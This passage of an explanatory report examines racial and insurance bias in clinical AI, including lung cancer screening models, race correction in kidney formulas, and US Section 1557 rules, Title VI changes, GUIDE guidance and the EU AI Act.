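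Age complicates comparisons between insurance groups. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, 81% of Medicare patients' X-rays were of people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% of Medicaid patients' X-rays. AUC differed significantly between insurance groups for 59 of the 117 models, but for none of them when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

### Three lung cancer models

Some of the strongest evidence of a racial gap in an image model comes from lung cancer screening, where doctors use CT scans to look for small lumps called nodules. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested three models that estimate cancer risk without using race. Venkadesh21 uses a small block of the scan around each nodule, while Sybil uses the whole scan. PanCan2b is a conventional formula based on the nodule's features and a few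 facts about the patient, such as age and family history.

The researchers used 5,911 scans from a large American screening trial. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave a specificity of 90% across all participants.

| Model | Sensitivity, white | Sensitivity, Black | False alarms, white | False alarms, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh21 | 69% | 39% | 10% | 7% |
| Sybil | 59% | 43% | 10% | 8% |
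| PanCan2b | 38% | 36% | 10% | 12% |

Only Venkadesh21 had a racial gap large enough for the confidence intervals not to overlap. Its gap was larger because it did much better than the other two models for white participants but about the same for Black participants. Of the 28 scans from Black participants with cancer, Venkadesh21 flagged about 11, Sybil 12 and PanCan2b 10. Replacing PanCan2b with Venkadesh21 at these thresholds would therefore have helped white participants a great deal but hardly helped Black participants.

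The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. At a lower threshold, set to find 90% of all cancers, Venkadesh21 found 90% of cancers in white participants and 82% in Black participants, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At both thresholds, Black participants had fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. This resembles the pattern Lotfinia and colleagues found, and suggests that the model gives Black participants lower scores overall. It may also be worse at telling which Black participants have cancer, since its AUC was 0.82 for Black participants and 0.89 for white participants, but that difference was not statistically significant.

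### How the researchers checked other explanations

Black and white participants differed in ways that might have made cancer harder to find. Gaur and colleagues identified the ten characteristics that differed most between the groups, including smoking history, high blood pressure, diabetes and height. They split the participants into two subgroups by each characteristic and compared sensitivity between Black and white participants within each subgroup. They considered a characteristic a possible explanation for the racial gap if the gap disappeared in both subgroups, and ruled it out otherwise.

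High blood pressure shows how this worked. About 54% of Black participants and 33% of white participants had been diagnosed with it.

| Sensitivity of Venkadesh21 | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| With high blood pressure | 65% | 19% |
| Without high blood pressure | 71% | 67% |

The model's sensitivity was slightly lower for white participants with high blood pressure than for those without it. If high blood pressure had been as common among white participants with cancer as among Black participants with cancer, sensitivity for white participants would have been about 68% instead of 69%. High blood pressure therefore accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 30-point gap. None of the other nine characteristics explained the gap either, and the researchers classified it as an unfair bias.

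That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain because there were so few cancers in Black participants. The 19% in the table is 3 scans out of 16, and the confidence interval for the overall figure of 39% runs from 23% to 59%. The researchers could not examine several characteristics at once, or tell whether the groups had different types of nodule. They also made 63 comparisons of sensitivity between groups, so a few large gaps could be due to chance.

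Gaur and colleagues think the probable cause is a lack of training data from Black participants, who made up only about 3% of the trial. The trial admitted only people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, which excludes many Black Americans who develop lung cancer after smoking less. Yet Sybil's developers used data from the same trial, and Sybil had a smaller racial gap. It was also less accurate for men than for women, although most participants were men. A group's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work for that group.

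### Race and insurance in written notes

Clinical notes may state a patient's race or insurance, and they also record doctors' impressions of the patient. *A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks* describes a model that read notes to detect opioid misuse and missed more cases among Black patients. Recalibrating the model reduced the gap. The review also cites evidence that language models can reproduce biases in medical records and recommend worse treatment for Black and Hispanic patients.

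Lotfinia and colleagues found that removing words for race from medical text left most of a racial gap in false alarms in place. They studied networks that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They removed 14 words for race and sex, and all ages, from one set of reports, and added a sentence stating each patient's race, sex and age to another set. The typical racial gap was 9.2 points with the words removed and 10.2 points with the sentence added.

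A more direct way to test a language model that gives advice is to submit the same case several times, changing only the patient's race, income or insurance. Suppose a model recommends a CT scan in 60% of chest pain cases when the patient is labeled "privately insured" and in 50% when the patient is labeled "uninsured". Nothing else in the notes differs, so the label must have caused the 10-point difference.

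Some differences in recommendations are justified. An uninsured patient may benefit from a cheaper drug or help with applying for Medicaid. But insurance has no bearing on whether a patient has a blocked artery, so it is no medical reason to recommend fewer scans. Likewise, race alone is no reason for a mental health referral. To judge which recommendation is right, researchers also need doctors' opinions on the case, because a model that recommends a scan equally often for everyone may still recommend too many or too few.

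A test that changes the patient's stated race in a clinical note detects only the effect of the words that change. If a doctor described a Black patient as "non-compliant" and a white patient with the same history as "struggling with side effects", the test would leave those descriptions in place. A model could pass it and still give the two patients different advice.

### Why deletion is not enough

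Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) want to end race correction in medical AI, but argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race from a model is not enough. They consider four ways race can enter: through variables already adjusted for race, as an explicit predictor, through proxies, and through separate models for each group. In each case, they find that the intuitive solution fails to eliminate bias, often because past practices still affect the data.

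Kidney function estimates in older records can depend on race even when a model has no race field. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 2019, when laboratories still multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 50 without the multiplier has 58 in the record, and deleting the race field does not change that number. The hospital could recalculate the estimate from the original blood test. But if the model predicts which patients will see a kidney specialist, its labels still reflect decisions doctors made when they saw 58.

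The other three also appeared in earlier cases: race as a predictor of bowel cancer recurrence, past spending as a proxy in the care-management algorithm, and separate lung function predictions for each racial group.

Abdalla and colleagues recommend tailoring solutions to each situation, involving people with different backgrounds and interests, and using models whose reasoning outsiders can inspect and audit. These are sensible aims, but developers still need a way to decide when a model is fair enough to use. Inspecting the reasoning is also hard when even specialists cannot see the relevant information, as with chest X-rays.

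Ending race correction may be the wrong goal for some models, as the surgeons and bone specialists who kept race in their calculators argued. For example, a lower threshold for Black participants would let Venkadesh21 detect more of their cancers, though it would also cause more false alarms. But two people with identical scans could then receive different advice because of their race, which critics objected to in the old kidney formula.

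## Rules for using race in clinical tools

US rules allow hospitals to use clinical tools that take account of race, such as a separate threshold for Black patients or a risk score with a race field. However, a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to look for such tools and try to prevent them from causing discrimination. The regulation is still in force, but since late 2025 the federal government has narrowed related civil rights rules and proposed to drop a requirement that software developers disclose how their models work.

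### Who must comply, and with what

Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers. Any provider that receives Medicare payments is covered, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), so nearly every US hospital has to comply.

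Section 92.210 of the regulation applies to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including both a kidney formula on a printed card and a neural network. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations, explains the requirements. The office regulates how hospitals and insurers use the tools and leaves regulation of the tools themselves to other agencies.

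Since July 2024, covered organisations have been prohibited from discriminating through their use of a tool. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

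Most clinical models qualify because age and sex are on the list. The care-management algorithm used both, so even it would qualify. Insurance type, postcode and past spending are not on the list. DLA Piper notes that the regulation does not directly address implicit bias, which causes much of the bias in medical AI. Venkadesh21, one of the lung cancer models, does not use race, age or sex as inputs. On a literal reading of the regulation, a hospital would have no duty to identify this model, although it missed a much larger share of cancers in Black participants than in white ones. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

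The civil rights office seems to read the duty more broadly than that. One of its examples is the pulse oximeter, which doesn't use race as an input but overestimates blood oxygen in some patients of colour. The office suggests that hospitals train staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble and audit how they use the device. A hospital would therefore be unwise to assume that a tool is exempt because it has no race field.

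### Whether a hospital may still use race

The regulation does not ban race as a predictor, but the civil rights office considers race more suspect than age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose. In the office's example of the old kidney formula, a hospital may keep the race multiplier but must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black do not lose referrals or transplant listings they would have received if recorded as non-Black.

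The hospital would therefore have to let a Black patient start building up transplant waiting time if the estimate was low enough without the multiplier. The multiplier would then not affect that decision, and there would be little reason to keep it. The office suggests switching to the newer formula, which does not use race, as one solution.

This test is harder to apply to a model in which race improves predictions for some groups at the expense of others, and the letter has no example of one. In the bowel cancer study, including race meant fewer missed recurrences among minority patients but more among white patients. The ban on discrimination protects white patients too, so if the office applied its kidney test to them, the hospital would have to offer closer follow-up to any white patient who would have received it with a different race on record.

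### What counts as a reasonable effort

The regulation does not prescribe particular steps. The civil rights office judges each case separately and expects more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small clinic. It also considers what was publicly known about the tool at the time, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or adapted it. A hospital with a standing process for evaluating its tools is in a stronger position.

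A hospital can identify tools by reading medical journals, asking vendors which inputs their products use, and keeping a register of the tools it uses. It can reduce the risk by training staff, letting them override a tool's recommendation, auditing results, and telling patients which tools carry a risk. The office suggests these steps but does not require them.

### A hospital buys a readmission model

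Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days, and nurses call everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%. The predictors include race and insurance type. The hospital takes Medicare patients, so the regulation applies to it, and because the model uses race, the hospital must assess it.

The civil rights office suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race. The hospital can do this by changing one field in a patient's record and running the model again. In the invented results below, the model subtracts 4 points from a patient's score if the patient is Black and 6 if the patient is uninsured, because both groups came back to this hospital less often in the training data.

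| Patient | Actual score | Score if recorded as white | Score if recorded as insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, insured | 28% | 32% | 28% |
| White, uninsured | 26% | 26% | 32% |
| Black, uninsured | 22% | 26% | 28% |

As in the kidney example, the insured Black patient misses a call only because of the race field, so the hospital must make a reasonable effort to correct this. The uninsured white patient misses a call only because of insurance type, which 92.210 does not require the hospital to address. The uninsured Black patient would not get a call even without the 4-point deduction for race, because the deduction for insurance would keep the score below 30%.

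The hospital could call everyone who would reach 30% under any recorded race, which would take more of the nurses' time. It could ask the vendor for a version trained without race, but that version might put more weight on insurance type, which is a proxy for race. It could also let nurses add patients they are worried about. The office recommends this kind of human review, but at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

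To detect label bias, the hospital would have to compare the health of patients with the same score, by race and by insurance type, because changing fields cannot reveal it. The regulation does not specify such a comparison, though the office lists audits of real-world performance among the possible measures. A careful hospital would include insurance in its audit anyway, since its calls are meant to reach patients who are likely to fall ill again.

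The hospital should also record what it asked the vendor, what it tested and what it changed, because its defence in an investigation would be that it made reasonable efforts.

### Intent and effect

Lawyers distinguish intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another without good reason. The care-management algorithm may be an example of disparate impact, since it disadvantaged Black patients although nobody seems to have intended that.

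Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For decades, federal agencies' regulations under Title VI covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms a group even without intent. In 2025 President Trump ordered the government to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible, and the Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations that December. HHS followed in July 2026, arguing that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance numbers by race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

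Patients have no other way to bring a disparate impact claim under Title VI. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit providers of care for older people, explains in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* that enforcement depended on the agencies because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue on this basis. It also notes that HHS's change applies only to Title VI.

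The wording of 92.210 is therefore unchanged, but its meaning is less certain. Section 1557 incorporates older civil rights laws, and courts can use those laws to interpret it. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity, holding that HHS had interpreted Title IX, the older law on sex discrimination, too broadly. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the regulation remained in force. A court could use Title VI to interpret the provisions on race just as narrowly. If it decided that "discrimination" meant only intentional discrimination, hospitals would still have to identify tools that use race, because that duty depends only on the inputs, but they would have less to correct.

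According to LeadingAge, the July 2026 change also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A clinic might have relied on that provision to defend a lower cancer threshold for Black patients or a schedule that equalises waiting times between racial groups. In September 2026, HHS (2026) found that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. The case shows that HHS is enforcing Section 1557 against uses of race, though it did not involve a clinical tool. Hospitals that use race to correct a disparity now face more legal risk than they did in 2024.

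### What developers have to disclose

Hospitals need to know what is in a model to assess it. In 2023 HHS introduced the first federal transparency requirements for predictive models in certified medical-record software, which supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices (HHS, 2023). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose 31 items about how they built, validated and maintained each tool. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label.

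In December 2025, ONC, the federal office that certifies this software, proposed to cut its requirements. The proposed version of its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria and revised seven, and one of the revisions would have abolished model cards. The final version (2026) followed in October, and most of it takes effect in late December 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final version kept most of the main aims but was much less sweeping. The proposal is therefore a poor guide to what developers must disclose from now on, and a hospital negotiating a contract should ask for the information directly.

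Weaker disclosure rules would also weaken 92.210 in practice. The civil rights office considers what a hospital knew about a tool, so a hospital that received no list of predictors from the vendor could more easily argue that its efforts were reasonable.

### Two ideas of equal treatment

A disagreement about what equal treatment means underlies these legal changes. One principle, anticlassification, is that institutions should treat people without regard to their group. Another, antisubordination, is that institutions should prevent disadvantaged groups from ending up worse off, even if that sometimes means taking account of race.

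Both principles count against the old kidney multiplier, which used race explicitly and delayed transplants for Black patients. They conflict over the bowel cancer model. Anticlassification favours the version without race, but that version is hard to accept under antisubordination because most of the recurrences it missed were among minority patients.

An outsider can check whether a tool complies with anticlassification by reading its list of predictors. The rule also protects patients from decisions based on the average of a group they did not choose to join. But the care-management algorithm met this standard, at least in excluding the race field, and still favoured white patients. A stricter version would also exclude proxies for race, but so many clinical variables are correlated with race that few useful predictors would remain.

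Antisubordination concerns results, which are what patients experience. But applying it requires deciding which groups are disadvantaged and how much others should give up for them. The race-aware model missed recurrences in additional white patients, who did nothing to cause the disparity. Much of the disagreement is about whether a procedure that ignores race is fair when its data come from an unequal health system.

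The 2024 regulation draws on both principles. A tool's inputs trigger the duty to assess it, but the civil rights office's examples are mostly about who loses care. The office has since moved towards anticlassification. Its director, Paula Stannard, said when announcing the July 2026 change that "civil rights laws protect Americans as individuals".

### GUIDE's test for keeping race

The most detailed professional guidance is meant to balance the two principles. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) lists 31 premises and recommendations from a panel of 14 experts in medicine, statistics, law, ethics and other fields. The panel revised the list over five rounds, and at least 75% of members agreed with each item.

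The panel's advice depends on whether patients want an accurate prediction or a favourable one. Someone deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy can be harmed by an estimate that is too high or too low, so they want an accurate one. GUIDE calls such decisions non-polar. Someone waiting for a scarce organ wants whatever score brings it sooner, and GUIDE calls that decision polar. A report for AHRQ and the US Preventive Services Task Force uses the same framework.

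For non-polar decisions, GUIDE accepts race as a predictor if its effect is statistically robust, makes a meaningful difference to care, and goes beyond what doctors could learn from other facts about the patient. Several earlier cases would fail at least one of these conditions:

| Tool | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Bowel cancer recurrence | Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, too few for a robust estimate |
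| Statins for heart disease | Including race changed only about 2% of decisions |
| Kidney function | A cystatin C test can do much of what the race multiplier did |

The case for using race is stronger in the fracture calculator FRAX, because fracture risk differs widely between racial groups. Researchers would still need to check whether other patient information could replace race. GUIDE does not set a general threshold for how much accuracy race must add to justify its use, because the panel thought the threshold could differ between clinical decisions.

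GUIDE is stricter about polar decisions. The panel worried that using race in models encourages doctors to think of medicine in racial terms, and would allow it only where leaving race out would harm people of colour. One example is the Black man who missed out on scarce statins under a race-unaware score. By contrast, the heart failure score that predicts a lower risk of in-hospital death for Black patients would be hard to justify for rationing care.

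In a polar decision, the most accurate model may produce the greatest total benefit but distribute it unequally, so the panel wants people with the relevant expertise to analyze fairness separately. Because there is no agreed definition of fairness, the panel also recommends consulting those affected, publishing the method, allowing revisions and providing a way to appeal.

The same model can be used for both polar and non-polar decisions. When nurses have time to call only some patients, they use the readmission score to ration a benefit, so the decision is polar. If a doctor uses the same score to help a patient decide how much support to arrange at home, the decision is non-polar. The panel advises great caution before using a model for a decision its developers did not intend.

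Under GUIDE, developers should also explain why they considered race and how they recorded it, hospitals should define race the same way when they use the model, and clinicians should tell patients when race affects a prediction. Ladin and colleagues warn developers that the usual measures of accuracy cannot detect label bias.

GUIDE reports a consensus of experts and does not test whether hospitals that follow it treat patients more fairly. It also has no legal force. Its condition for polar decisions concerns harm to people of colour specifically, while Section 1557 protects people of every race, so following GUIDE would not guarantee that a hospital complied with the law.

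### Proposals for hospital leaders

As federal requirements shrink, hospitals' own decisions matter more. Runquist, writing in November 2026, urges the executives who choose and monitor AI tools to set up oversight before using a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. He bases this advice on existing frameworks, including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. His main addition is to assign each decision to a particular part of the hospital's leadership.

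Runquist provides criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a predictor rather than removing it automatically. This fits the evidence from cancer and heart risk scores, where the effect of removing race depended on the decision being made.

Runquist's sample contract clauses could replace some of the information that hospitals would lose without model cards. For the readmission model, a contract could require the vendor to list the predictors, define the label, describe the patients in the training data and report error rates by race and insurance type. A large hospital group may be able to insist on these terms, but a small clinic has little bargaining power. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A federal disclosure rule, by contrast, gives every buyer the same information.

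### Using race data to look for bias in Europe

European law bans processing data about racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices. They may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

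This exception lets developers use race to test or correct a model, but does not by itself allow them to use race as a predictor. The penalised kidney failure model, which used race in training but not in the finished model, is closer to this approach than the old kidney formula was. The exception applies to developers, whereas 92.210 puts the duty on the hospitals and insurers that use a tool. A European developer could use the exception to compare how sick patients of different races are at the same score, but only where health systems record race, and many in Europe do not.
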